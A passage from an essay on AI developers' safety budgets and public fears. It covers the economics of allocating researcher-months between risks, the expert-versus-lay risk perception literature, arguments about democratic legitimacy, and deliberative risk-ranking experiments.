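The $1,000 shouldn't be taken at face value for another reason. Sunstein points out that it would be odd to pay the same $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of losing $900 as to remove a one-in-1,000 chance, yet people do something similar when a hazard frightens them. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* describes research in which the amount most people would pay to avoid an emotive hazard varied little even when its probability varied enormously. When the threat was only a $20 penalty, they would pay 18 times as much to avoid a more likely loss. Willingness to pay is therefore a poor guide to how dangerous people think a dreaded risk is, though it may still be a fair guide to how much they dread it.

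Counting relief from fear as a benefit creates bad incentives, though. Anyone who can frighten the public, including rivals and campaigners who are wrong, gains some control over how a developer spends its safety budget. And if relief is the only benefit, a fake treatment plant would do as much good as a real one and cost less, at least until the residents found out. A developer that spent money on safety measures for show would run the same risk of being found out.

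Correcting the mistaken belief might be cheaper. Sunstein thinks governments should generally try information first, and should act on an excessive fear only if information won't help and the benefits of acting outweigh the costs. Suppose a $50,000 campaign would convince 40% of Happyville that the water is safe. It would save $200,000 in bottled water and fear, a net gain of $150,000. That makes it a better buy than the $400,000 plant, which gains $100,000, but a worse one than the $250,000 plant, which gains $250,000.

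In Portney's story, information has already failed to reassure the residents because they don't trust the person providing it. Americans also trust AI developers much less than they trust independent experts. Paying outside researchers to study the feared risk, and letting them publish whatever they find, would probably reassure more people than a company blog post. The research could also show that the fear was justified.

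### Splitting 100 researcher-months

Happyville's residents would pay for their treatment plant with money they would otherwise spend on themselves, but a developer with a fixed safety budget would have to fund work on a feared risk by cutting work on another.

Suppose a developer has 100 researcher-months to divide between two risks that would be equally harmful if they happened. One is a major cyberattack carried out with its model, which experts think has a 5% chance. The other is widespread dependence on chatbots, which the public fears but experts put at 0.1%. These probabilities are invented.

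Suppose also that effort has logarithmic returns, meaning that each doubling of effort prevents the same amount of extra harm, so going from one month of work to two achieves as much as going from 50 to 100. If a risk has probability *p* and already gets *x* months of work, the value of a little more work is proportional to *p* ÷ *x*. The developer prevents the most harm when this figure is the same for both risks, which happens when the months are in proportion to the probabilities. Under these assumptions, the proportional rule in ISO 31000 is exactly right, and dependence gets 0.1 ÷ 5.1 of the budget, or about 2 months.

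If there is a 5% chance that the experts are wrong about dependence and that its true probability is 10%, the effective probability is (95% × 0.1%) + (5% × 10%), or about 0.6%. Dependence now gets about 11 months.

Moving from 2 months to 11 is worthwhile as long as the chance that the experts are wrong is above about 1.8%. This threshold is low because the developer gains about 56 times as much from the extra nine months if the experts are wrong as it loses if they are right.

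The next table changes one assumption at a time, starting from the 11-month case.

| Assumption | Months for dependence |
|---|---|
| 5% chance of expert error, true probability then 10% | 11 |
| Experts estimate zero instead of 0.1% | 9 |
| Chance of expert error is 1% | 4 |
| Chance of expert error is 10% | 18 |
| True probability is only 1% if the experts are wrong | 3 |
| Dependence would do a tenth as much harm | 1 |
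| Work on dependence is half as effective | 6 |
| Existing safeguards already do the work of 10 months on each risk | 3 |
| Every month of work achieves the same, however many came before | 0 |

The experts' estimate of the feared risk hardly matters. Cutting it from 0.1% to zero takes away only about two months, because more than four fifths of the effective probability comes from the chance that the experts are wrong. Arguing over 0.1% versus 0.01% would therefore be a waste of time. It would be much more useful to know how often experts have been wrong about other hazards, and by how much.

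The shape of the returns matters at least as much. Logarithmic returns make the first few weeks of work on any risk very valuable, so every risk gets some effort. This is plausible when nobody has looked at a problem before. If general safeguards already provide some protection, the justified special effort falls to 3 months, or to zero without the allowance for expert error. A project might also need a minimum number of people to achieve anything. If useful work on dependence takes at least 20 months, spending 11 on it would achieve nothing.

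Experts can be wrong about cyberattacks too. If there is a 5% chance that the true probability of an attack is 50%, work on dependence gets 8 months instead of 11.

A more serious difficulty is that the public has many fears. Suppose the developer makes the same allowance for expert error on ten of them, each with an effective probability of 0.6%. Those ten would take about 54 of the 100 months, leaving less than half for the risk that experts consider by far the most likely. The developer could make the same allowance for any number of unlikely risks that nobody fears. The possibility of expert error is therefore a reason to spread effort more widely, but it is a reason to favour feared risks only if the fear is evidence that the experts' estimate is wrong.

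A public fear is sometimes evidence that the experts are wrong. *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024) gives the example of a woman who may judge her risk of breast cancer from facts about herself that treatment guidelines don't use. Similarly, a teacher who has watched pupils stop attempting problems on their own has evidence that a panel of AI specialists may lack. A fear that people picked up from a film is very little evidence that the experts are wrong. A developer could reasonably assume a 5% or 10% chance of expert error when the fear is like the teacher's, and well under 1% when it came from a film.

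### When safety budgets compete

The allocation example assumes that every month spent on dependence is a month taken from work on cyberattacks, which is true if the same people do both jobs. A developer that moves an engineer from testing models for hacking ability to studying lonely users loses all the testing she would have done in that time.

The developer loses much less work on cyberattacks if studying the public's fears takes different people. A clinical psychologist who studies dependence would probably not have been testing for cyberattacks otherwise, and neither would a labour economist who studies job loss. If their salaries come out of the product or policy budget, the developer gives up some product features or some lobbying, and the hacking tests carry on. Suppose that each month of work on dependence takes only half a month from work on cyberattacks. The developer could then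 do 21 months of work on dependence while losing the same 11 months or so of work on cyberattacks. The rest of the effort comes out of the company's other activities.

Separate budgets don't always stay separate. A finance director may group psychologists and security engineers under a single "safety" line in next year's budget, and cut one to pay for the other. The total can also grow, if public concern persuades executives to spend more on safety than they otherwise would. An outsider who wants to know whether work on a feared risk is taking resources from other safety work should look at what happened to the other teams' staff and computing power after the new work began.

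Management attention is harder to expand than staff, because the same few executives decide whether to release a model, whatever the risk. If they spend an hour of a two-hour review on a minor fear, they have only an hour for everything else, and hiring more psychologists won't change that. Several teams can run their tests during the same three weeks, however, so an extra test delays the release further only if it takes longer than the others.

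Some safeguards protect against several risks at once. A system that detects worrying patterns of use could flag both a hacker and someone who talks to a chatbot for ten hours a day. If a developer has divided its effort between two risks in the best way, the last month spent on each is equally valuable. A month spent on a shared safeguard is then better if it is more than half as effective against each risk as a month of specialised work. So a developer should check whether it can extend something it is already building before it sets up a separate team for a feared risk.

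The opportunity-cost objection is therefore strong when work on the feared risk would take the developer's scarcest engineers or a lot of executives' time, but weak when the work needs other specialists with their own funding or requires only a small addition to a shared system.

### When to investigate first

In the allocation example, 11 months is a compromise between the 2 months that dependence would need if the experts are right and the 67 it would need if they are wrong and its true probability is 10%. A developer that could find out which is true before committing its staff would avoid spending too much or too little time on it.

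Suppose the developer can run a two-month study of heavy chatbot users that would detect a real problem 80% of the time and raise a false alarm 10% of the time. If the result is reassuring, the chance that the experts are wrong falls from 5% to about 1%, and the developer spends about 4 of the remaining 98 months on dependence. If the result is worrying, the chance rises to about 30%, and the developer spends about 37 months on dependence. Under the same assumptions as before, the study would be worth running if it took less than about 7 months. A study that was never wrong would be worth running if it took less than about 15 months.

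These figures assume real doubt about whether the experts are right. If the experts had a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, even a perfect study would be worth little more than half a month. Happyville is in this position because ten leading assessors have already tested the water, and the Director would learn almost nothing from an eleventh test. There is much less expert evidence on cognitive dependency, so a modest study could change a developer's view a great deal.

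A study is also useless if the developer would do the same thing whatever the result. If managers have already decided that dependence isn't their problem, they should skip the two-month study. If a likely remedy, such as stopping a chatbot from begging users to stay, takes less time than the study, the developer may as well try it and see whether it helps.

Investigating first works best for harms that build up slowly and leave traces, as dependence and job loss probably would. It is less useful for a sudden disaster that gives no warning, because finding no early cases is weak evidence that none is coming. The developer also has to be able to act on what it learns. If a chatbot runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can still change it a month after release. But once it has published a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run the model, it can't take them back. Any study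 of a feared risk from that model therefore needs to finish before publication, and the resulting delay counts against doing the study.

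## Whether the public's priorities have a claim on a private developer

The economic case for working on a feared risk depends on what the work would achieve. Many people argue that a developer that exposes millions of people to a risk should also give weight to what those people want, even when it knows more than they do.

Legal scholars and philosophers have argued about a similar duty for decades, but mostly in relation to governments.

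### Values and blunders

Sunstein holds that "democratic governments should respond to people's values, not to their blunders". A blunder is a factual mistake that comes from relying on a mental shortcut. For example, people tend to underestimate the danger of diabetes and to overestimate the danger of tornadoes because they can easily picture one.

*Democratic Decision Making and the Psychology of Risk* (Christiansen and Hallsson, 2017) explains how Sunstein would put the principle into practice. Scientists estimate how likely each harm is, and economists estimate what avoiding it is worth, using evidence such as the extra wages people demand for dangerous jobs. Officials then compare costs and benefits. This process still takes account of the public's values, but not its estimates of the danger. Sunstein's defenders can add that frightened people would agree with the scientists if they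 had time to think it through.

In *Fear of Democracy*, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues (2005) dispute this account of why people are afraid, arguing that people judge a risk partly by whether the activity fits their idea of a good society. People who admire business and dislike state control tend to think factories are safe, while people who blame industry for inequality tend to think they are dangerous. Officials who dismiss such fears as irrational are therefore overriding people's values as well as correcting their facts.

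Christiansen and Hallsson describe a later experiment by Kahan's team that supports part of this. Participants had to say which conclusion a small table of results supported. When the table was about a skin cream, fewer than half got it right, and people who were good with numbers did better whatever their politics. When similar numbers were about gun control and crime, skill with numbers helped people mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Liberals did well when the figures showed that gun control reduced crime, and conservatives did well when the figures showed the opposite.

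Careful thinkers disagree with one another about climate change, gun control and fracking more than other people do, so fears about these risks don't come only from hasty thinking. But most risks don't divide people this way. Americans aren't culturally divided over mobile-phone radiation or artificial sweeteners, and those who know more science are more likely to agree with the experts about them.

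Fear of job loss from AI crosses party lines, so it doesn't look like an expression of political identity. It is also hard to explain as a mistake, since the most educated people worry about it more than the least educated.

Sunstein (2006), in *Misfearing*, replied that cultural bias is itself flawed reasoning, because people copy the views of those around them and their moral and political commitments distort their judgment of the facts. Governments therefore need not act on a false belief, even if it comes from a sincere value.

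Kahan and Slovic (2006), in *Cultural Evaluations of Risk*, answered that worldviews shape experts' risk assessments too, and that a genuine commitment to democracy rules out "simply dismissing" the public's assessments. Christiansen and Hallsson report that Kahan and Slovic also conceded they had "overstated" their position if they seemed to want respect for every culturally grounded belief, however wrong.

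With that concession, both sides accept that a government need not act on a plain factual error. They still disagree about how much of a typical risk judgment is factual, and Kahan and Slovic have the stronger argument. The Delphi panel's severity scale, for instance, had to treat different kinds of harm as equivalent, so a developer that cites the panel's low rating for overreliance is partly citing a judgment about which harms matter.

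A demand for protection also mixes facts and values. Two people can agree that AI has a one in 1,000 chance of making a generation unable to think independently, but disagree about whether a developer should work to prevent it. The one who wants action may think the loss would be worse. A poll on whether people are worried can't distinguish that person from someone who overestimates the odds.

### How fears spread

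*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes how a fear can become widespread without much new evidence. Someone who knows little about a danger hears other people worrying about it and reasonably assumes that they know something. Someone else has doubts but keeps quiet, or joins in, to avoid disapproval. Each repetition makes the danger easier to call to mind and therefore seem more likely, because people tend to judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of examples.

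This weakens the evidence that a large poll provides. The roughly 33,000 Americans who told Anthropic that they worried about job loss did not observe the labour market independently of one another, and many may have been reacting to the same few news stories.

Campaigners can set off this process deliberately. Kuran and Sunstein give the example of American suicide hotlines, which supply journalists with stories about suicides over the Christmas holidays, when donors are especially generous, although the suicide rate is not unusually high. Companies do this too, for example by publicising a few enormous damages awards to build support for limits on lawsuits. An AI developer could do the same by warning loudly about one danger and then citing public concern as its reason for working on it.

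But a fear that campaigners have promoted may still be justified. Kuran and Sunstein think the hotlines' publicity may well prevent more deaths than it causes. They also point out that campaigns can help people speak up about real harms. If complaining about second-hand smoke makes a person seem prissy, many people who suffer from it will say nothing until someone makes the complaint respectable. A developer therefore shouldn't dismiss a fear just because an advocacy group has promoted it.

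Kuran and Sunstein want to shield civil servants from sudden public alarm, but they don't want experts to make every decision. They would let a government regulate coal-fired power stations before bicycles, even if regulating bicycles would save more lives, as long as people understood the facts and, after reflection, had reasons for treating the two risks differently.

### The consent of those exposed

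In *Risk and Rationality*, Shrader-Frechette (1991) argues that only the people affected have the right to consent to a hazard that others want to impose on them. Laypeople may judge the hazard badly, but they "often have the right to be wrong". She does not address risks that people choose for themselves, such as diet drinks.

Under Shrader-Frechette's proposals, a company that wanted to build a hazardous plant would have to negotiate with nearby residents. They could ask for compensation, independent monitoring and a say in how the plant operated, and they would get funding to bargain on equal terms. National safety standards would still apply, so a poor town couldn't accept money in exchange for safety below the legal minimum. If negotiation failed, scientists would present competing assessments to a citizen panel or similar body, and the final decision would be democratic. Shrader-Frechette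 points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a citizen board reviewed the safety rules for genetic engineering research and the city council unanimously approved its recommendations.

One objection is that nobody could run a vaccination programme if every citizen had to agree to it. Shrader-Frechette replies that a person's right to refuse ends where the refusal would endanger others. Another objection is that compensating people for every risk would be impractical. She answers that people keep a right even when it is inconvenient to honour, and that governments could begin with the worst hazards.

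Her distinction between chosen and imposed risks separates the public's main fears about AI. An adult who uses a chatbot every day has chosen to do so and can stop. A translator whose clients switch to AI has not agreed to anything. Children are somewhere in between, especially if their school tells them to use a chatbot. The consent argument therefore seems to give more support to people who fear losing their jobs than to adults who fear becoming dependent. (Adult users can only consent to a risk they know about, so a developer should at least tell them what it has learned about dependence.)

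But Shrader-Frechette's examples are mostly threats to health, such as toxic waste. Market economies don't normally require a business to get permission from the people whose work its products will replace. A translator may deserve help from society without having a right to veto translation software. A developer also couldn't negotiate with everyone its AI model might affect, whereas the neighbours of a waste site are fairly easy to identify.

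A right to refuse a hazard is also different from a right to direct a company's staff. Residents' right to refuse a plant lets them stop it from being built, but it doesn't by itself let them decide how many engineers should work on each of its safety systems. Under Shrader-Frechette's argument, the public would have more power over whether a developer may release a model than over how it divides its safety budget.

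### Three things a democracy might owe

Christiansen and Hallsson distinguish three demands people make of democratic governments: to respond to citizens' preferences, to act for reasons everyone could accept, and to let the public deliberate. To see what each requires when the public has its facts wrong, suppose residents want a phone mast removed because they believe it causes cancer, but scientists agree that it doesn't.

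Christiansen and Hallsson hold that a government that responds to preferences should respond to what people would want if they accepted the facts. The government need not remove the mast if the residents would then stop objecting, but it should take their preference into account if they would still want the mast moved because it is ugly.

Nobody can observe what people would want if they believed something different. A government that follows the polls will act on false beliefs, but one that ignores them may disregard people's values along with their mistakes. Christiansen and Hallsson call this the "responsiveness dilemma". They don't think cost-benefit analysis solves it. Surveys of what people would pay for safety can suffer from the same biases as other surveys, and analysts usually discard the answers of people who refuse to put a price on safety.

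It is easier to act for reasons that everyone could accept. The government can leave the mast in place if its decision rests on established facts and on aims that residents share, such as good phone coverage and protecting health. The decision is then legitimate even if many residents are still angry.

If scientists are unsure, more than one decision can be legitimate. Christiansen and Hallsson imagine that the evidence does not settle whether gun control saves lives. A government could then reasonably adopt or reject gun control, and neither side could call the decision illegitimate merely because it relied on a different reading of the evidence.

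Deliberation matters more when people are wrong, because discussion gives them a chance to change their minds. Christiansen and Hallsson cite evidence that people with opposing worldviews come closer to agreeing on the facts when they discuss them. Deliberation can also partly resolve the responsiveness dilemma, since officials can find out what residents want once the residents have examined the evidence, instead of guessing.

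A government can therefore meet all of these demands without acting as if a false belief were true. But Christiansen and Hallsson assume that experts agree, and on AI they often don't. In the earlier example, a developer with 100 researcher-months gave about 2 of them to dependence on chatbots when experts put its probability at 0.1%. If experts could say only that the probability was between 0.1% and 1%, the justified effort would be between about 2 and 17 months. The developer couldn't determine scientifically how cautious to be within that range, so the public's wishes could reasonably influence the choice, though they couldn't justify spending 60 months.

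### Does a company have the duties of a state?

The main reason to treat developers like governments is that some of their decisions affect people who have no say in them. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a private developer has a serious legitimacy problem once its decisions could affect humanity as a whole. Cooper (2023), in *Bridging Deliberative Democracy and Deployment of Societal-Scale Technology*, argues that a small group of developers can't foresee every risk to the many professions and groups that use a system, let alone represent those people.

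Developers may also be taking over a job that used to be public. In the United States, elected representatives, regulators and experts have largely decided together how safe critical systems must be. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises AI companies for trying to set safety thresholds themselves. Anthropic's own survey found that few Americans trust them to do it. That distrust makes a company's assurance that it has considered everyone's interests less useful, though it doesn't prove that the company lacks the right to decide, since people can also distrust a legitimate court.

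In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) opposes calls for broader and deeper public participation in decisions about AI. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024) summarise and then criticise his argument in *Beyond Participatory AI*. On their summary, he argues that participation needs a strong justification because it is slow and expensive and can lead to worse decisions. Participation in state decisions has such a justification because states coerce people, shape their whole lives and bind them into shared systems. Himmelreich argues that AI does none of this on its own. For example, a court that uses AI to help with sentencing was already coercive without it. He still favours public deliberation about how to govern AI, and *Democratizing AI from a Sociotechnical Perspective* counts him among those who would leave the task to existing political institutions.

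Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people can no longer opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts depend on it. They want representatives of the affected groups to have real power, including the power to refuse a system, though they don't want everyone to take part in designing it.

Their reply is stronger against the industry as a whole than against any one company. A patient may be unable to avoid AI in hospitals, but the hospital chose the system and the government could regulate it. People are much freer to avoid a chatbot they use at home for fun than to avoid a tax authority. The case for giving a developer state-like duties is therefore strongest when its product affects people who can't avoid it and no public body can protect them.

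Even then, the developer would have trouble finding out what the public wants. Its customers are a poor substitute for the public, since people who avoid chatbots for fear of becoming dependent are missing from its user data. A national poll leaves out people in other countries, who may use the same model or lose work because of it. If the developer misread the public, voters couldn't remove its board as they can remove a government. A developer that claimed to act on the public's behalf could gain political power without becoming more accountable.

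Two recent papers share this worry. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that good procedures can make a company's use of power fairer but don't explain why it should have that power at all. It recommends binding legal limits and ways for affected people to challenge a company's rules. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) examines the constitution Anthropic wrote to guide the behaviour of its Claude models. It praises the document's openness and accepts that Anthropic has shown the public can help write one. But it argues that openness is not democratic authorisation and that public institutions should have the final authority.

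These are good reasons for developers to obey public decisions and not obstruct them, but weaker reasons to ignore the public until a law is passed. A developer has to divide its safety budget this year whatever legislators do, and its choices will affect the public whether or not it consults them. Often legislators have not yet considered a risk, but sometimes they have considered it and decided to leave it alone, and a company should then be slower to claim that it is filling a gap.

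### Does legitimacy require spending or a fair hearing?

Some arguments for a broader view of AI safety sound like arguments for following public opinion. In 2023, the philosopher Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, objected to a narrowly technical approach and called for more work on how AI's risks arise from the social systems around it ("AI safety on whose terms?", summarised in Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*). *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) similarly proposes judging all work to prevent harm from AI on its merits, including work on bias, misinformation and privacy.

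In Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*, the investor Mike Solana complains that the broader definition confuses threats to human civilisation with disputes about diversity in AI-generated pictures. But a developer can count both as safety issues and still spend far more on one of them. The broader definition stops a developer from excluding job loss or dependence just because they are social problems, but it doesn't require the developer to spend more on them because the public is afraid.

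Suppose two developers are deciding what to do about dependence on chatbots. One sees an alarming poll and assigns 11 researcher-months to the problem, without explaining why or asking anyone what worries them. The other plans to spend 2 researcher-months. It publishes its estimates and reasons, gives outside researchers data on heavy users, and invites teachers and parents to challenge the plan before it is final.

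The first developer may do more to reduce dependence, but it could drop its project after the next poll without anyone outside knowing why. People affected by the second developer have more control over what happens to them, because they can see how it reached its decision and have a chance to change it. If legitimacy is about the right to impose a decision, the second developer has the better claim to it, even though it spends less.

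But the hearing has to be able to change the budget. Suppose the teachers and parents persuade the second developer that widespread dependence would be ten times as bad as it had assumed. If the other assumptions stay the same, the right amount of work rises from 2 months to about 17. The developer would be doing the extra work because of their judgment of how bad the harm would be, which they are well placed to make. If they showed only that many people were frightened, the developer would owe them an explanation but not another 15 months of work.

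The public and experts could also share the decision. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes arrangements in which the public suggests the reasons that matter and experts add missing ones or veto some. For a safety budget, lay people could judge how bad and how unfair each harm would be, and experts could estimate how likely it is and what would reduce it. A developer could, for example, try this by having members of the public study and rank risks.

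Such a process also takes effort, because someone has to prepare the evidence, answer criticism and arrange access for outsiders, and executives have to read the results. That would be excessive for a minor risk that a small product change could fix. Some evidence also has to stay private. A developer can publish how much it spends on preventing weapons misuse but withhold test results that would help someone build a weapon, and it can let outside reviewers see those results in confidence.

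A company can explain itself without waiting for its rivals or a new law. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) accepts that developers can't solve the problem of controlling AI on their own, but asks each of them to answer publicly for how it handles control and accountability.

People who face a serious harm they can't avoid may have a claim to be protected as well as heard. If a developer finds that its model is damaging children's ability to learn, it should fix or withdraw the model, even if it consulted the public very well. But that duty comes from the damage, and it would exist even if no member of the public had noticed.

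### The public-relations objection

A developer has a commercial reason to prefer safety work that people will notice. A new team for teenagers' wellbeing makes a better announcement than a small improvement in the detection of cyberattacks. If developers direct safety effort toward what the public fears, some of that effort will probably go to whatever earns the most goodwill or seems most likely to prevent regulation.

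Consulting the public can serve the same purpose. Maas and Moreno Inglés warn of "participation-washing", in which a company uses public involvement to make its existing plans look legitimate. People may attend meetings and answer questionnaires without any power over the result. An essay published by New Global Politics similarly complains that companies promising to use AI for "social good" rarely say who decides what is good or who will benefit.

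Christiansen and Hallsson give a political example of an empty concession. A French law allowed abortion only in an "emergency", which helped to win over conservatives. But the law didn't define an emergency, and nobody could question a woman's statement that she was in one, so the conservatives got no actual restriction. A developer would be offering the public much the same thing if it set up a dependence team that couldn't change the chatbot.

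Safety work can be useful even when the motive is self-interested. If a developer stops its chatbot from begging users to stay, lonely users benefit even if the idea came from the marketing department. But visible safety work could take staff from more valuable projects, or reassure people about a product that is no safer.

This danger extends beyond popular fears. A developer can publicise its work on catastrophic risks partly because the warnings make its models sound powerful. To save money, it can also quote experts who doubt a public fear. Refusing to work on popular fears would therefore not remove public relations from its decisions.

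Outsiders can look for signs that the work has consequences. They can ask whether independent researchers may publish unwelcome results, whether the team has ever delayed or changed a product, and whether its budget came from marketing or from other safety teams. A developer could make this easier by announcing publicly, before a study begins, which results would lead it to change the product. For example, it could say what it would do if heavy users turned out to be losing the ability to work without the chatbot.

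## Experiments on what lay people and experts do with the same information

If the public fears a risk because it lacks facts that experts have, a developer can publish those facts and expect the fear to fade. Publishing them will achieve much less if the two groups care about different things, or if people don't believe what developers tell them. Polls rarely distinguish between ignorance, different values and distrust, because all three can produce the same worried answer, but experiments can distinguish them somewhat better.

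### Thirty hazards and four groups

In the late 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked Americans how risky they thought 30 activities and technologies were, from vaccinations to nuclear power. *Rating the Risks* compares three lay groups (members of the League of Women Voters, students, and members of a service club for business and professional people) with a group of risk experts. Each person gave the item they considered safest a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant 20 times as risky as the safest item.

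The League members and the students ranked nuclear power as the greatest risk, while the club members ranked it eighth and the experts 20th. But the experts thought X-rays, surgery and swimming were riskier than the lay groups did.

The psychologists then compared the ratings with annual deaths, which they could estimate for 25 of the hazards. The correlation, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.92 for the experts and between 0.50 and 0.62 for the lay groups. The experts apparently used "risky" to mean that something kills a lot of people each year.

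Lay people meant something broader by "risk". They gave higher ratings to hazards they dreaded and to those where a mishap was likely to be fatal. The psychologists could predict the League members' and students' ratings almost perfectly from these two judgments and people's own estimates of deaths in a normal year and in a disastrous one. Unfamiliarity seems to have mattered less by itself, but it often came with other unwelcome qualities. For example, people saw nuclear power as unfamiliar, involuntary, uncontrollable and dreadful.

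The experts described the hazards in much the same way as lay people did, including seeing nuclear power as unusually dreaded and unfamiliar. But none of these qualities was related to how risky the experts said a hazard was. This is decent evidence that the gap between the two groups comes partly from values, or at least from how they define risk. Similarly, someone alarmed by dependence on chatbots may accept that it will kill almost nobody.

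The groups probably disagreed about facts too. Almost 40% of the lay respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official study of reactor safety had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about one in two million per year. (The comparison is unfair to any respondents who were also counting people who would die of cancer years later.)

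### How much better experts judge risks

Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine studies that had compared experts with lay people. They found little evidence that experts judge risks differently from the public, or more accurately. They criticise the methods of the early research and argue that later studies often compared groups that differed in more than expertise. If most of the experts in a sample are well-paid men, for instance, their lower concern may have more to do with income and gender than with knowledge. The same problem affects surveys of AI experts, whose answers also differed by gender.

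The evidence on whether experts judge risks more accurately than lay people is especially thin. *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgments* (Wright, Bolger and Rowe, 2002) reports that only one earlier study had tested this. In that study, 15 experts from mixed backgrounds came closer than lay people to the true number of deaths from various causes. When Wright and colleagues compared insurance underwriters with university students, both groups were quite good at ranking lethal events by likelihood.

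That is a reason to be modest about expert judgment, but not to dismiss it. Everyone hears about car crashes and heart attacks, so students have had plenty of chances to learn which is more common, but very few people have been able to learn whether an AI model could help a novice make a weapon. A developer has more reason to trust experts who have run relevant tests than experts who only work in the field.

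People who know a subject well can also disagree with one another. *Intuitive toxicology* (Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, 1992) found large differences between toxicologists and lay people, but also differences among toxicologists in industry, universities and government. The toxicologists were sharply divided over whether animal studies can predict a chemical's effect on human health. Someone can therefore hear about that dispute and remain worried about a chemical without ignoring the science.

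### Why reassurance often fails

In *Science, Values, and Risk*, Kunreuther and Slovic (1997) argue that ignorance alone can't explain the public's fears, which also depend heavily on values and distrust. They also point out that experts' figures depend on choices about what to measure. For example, between 1950 and 1970, coal mining became much safer per ton of coal but slightly more dangerous per worker. A government that needs the coal might care about the risk per ton, but a union leader would care about the risk per worker.

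Experts are also sensitive to wording. Kunreuther and Slovic describe an experiment in which people chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the researchers presented the statistics as chances of survival, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% when they presented the same statistics as chances of death. The wording affected doctors as strongly as the other participants.

The role of distrust is harder to assess. Surveys link distrust to a belief that risks are unacceptably high, but Margolis, in *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition*, suggests the belief may cause the distrust. People who are sure that nuclear waste is dangerous will distrust anyone who says it is safe. He notes that by the 1990s Americans had lost trust in government and companies but still trusted doctors and scientists, yet reassuring reports from distinguished scientific panels had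 little effect on the most contested issues.

Margolis thinks the real problem is that people notice a danger but not what they would give up to avoid it, so they decide it is better to be safe than sorry. When US regulators proposed banning the sweetener saccharin as a suspected carcinogen, the public pressed Congress to block the ban. Anyone who used saccharin could easily see what they would lose. Margolis found similar shifts in a series of cases, but he chose the cases himself. People may also have liked saccharin more than they trusted the evidence against it.

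If people are afraid because they distrust the developer, they should find independent researchers more reassuring. If Margolis is right, they will often disbelieve independent researchers too, and the developer would do better to explain which other safety work it would have to give up. The developer could test both explanations in one survey by showing everyone the same finding, randomly varying whether it is attributed to the developer or to independent researchers, and telling half the respondents what a new project would displace.

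### Ranking risks after studying them

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a procedure in which lay people study a whole set of risks before ranking them. Florig, Morgan and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (I)*, give experts the job of preparing the information and leave the ranking to the participants. A typical workshop goes as follows:

1. Experts decide how to divide up the risks and which attributes to describe, such as average deaths per year, the worst plausible event and how uncertain the estimates are. They write a summary sheet for each risk in a standard format.
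2. Each participant reads the sheets and ranks the risks alone.
3. Participants rank the attributes by importance. The organisers use the answers to calculate a second ranking of the risks, and participants consider why it differs from their own.
4. The group discusses the risks with a facilitator and agrees on a joint ranking.
5. Each participant makes a final private ranking, which can depart from the group's.

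The third step checks whether people's rankings fit their own values. Someone might say that deaths matter most but give the top rank to a hazard that rarely kills anyone. They may have misread a sheet, or they may care about something they hadn't mentioned. They can then correct the ranking or their stated reasons.

Florig and colleagues built a test case around 22 health and safety risks at a fictitious middle school. In *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001) tried it with 218 risk managers and found that the managers' direct rankings matched the calculated ones reasonably well. *Evaluating an analytic-deliberative method for ranking environmental risks* reports similar consistency among participants in China, who also agreed with one another more as the exercise went on.

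Risk managers compare hazards for a living, so their consistency is weak evidence that lay people can do the same. In autumn 2012, 26 members of the American public ranked ten disasters, accidents and terrorist attacks in workshops that lasted five or six hours. On average, they ended up more concerned about pandemic flu, hurricanes, earthquakes and tornadoes than about any form of terrorism. The average correlation between two people's rankings rose from 0.29 to 0.77 in one group, but only from 0.44 to 0.54 in another, and the smaller rise could have been due to chance.

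Some of that agreement may have been conformity. Participants' final private rankings depended more on their group's ranking than on their own first ranking, although they said the discussions had encouraged different views. They also never agreed how much to worry about terrorists setting off a nuclear bomb, which one group ranked first and another ranked sixth. They disagreed about how likely it was, and the estimates on the summary sheets were too uncertain to resolve this. A panel of lay people would probably have the same difficulty with AI that escapes human control.

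The evidence is mixed on whether deliberation brings the public closer to experts. In one comparison, lay people who received detailed information about 28 hazards still ranked 18 of them significantly differently from experts. Their rankings closely resembled those of lay people who received no information, and trust was an important predictor of how they ranked the hazards. These results are evidence that ignorance is not the main cause of the gap.

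But 2,065 people who assessed 12 environmental risks produced a ranking similar to an earlier expert assessment when they compared all 12, though they had differed from it when they judged each risk on its own. The two groups assessed different hazards by different methods, so it isn't clear why only one moved towards the experts. Still, many AI polls let people express worry about as many harms as they like. Before a developer concludes that the public wants a dependence team, it should ask people to choose between that team and the others it could fund.

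The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that studies how the public can help govern technology, ran a similar exercise with OpenAI in 2023. It asked about 1,000 Americans to prioritise AI risks by voting on statements and adding their own. Overreliance on technology that people don't understand was a leading concern, so the fear of dependence doesn't seem to disappear when people have to set priorities. But voting on statements takes much less thought than a day-long workshop, and because no randomly chosen group received expert evidence, the exercise can't show whether such evidence would have changed the result.

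### A talk and a set of readings

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions.

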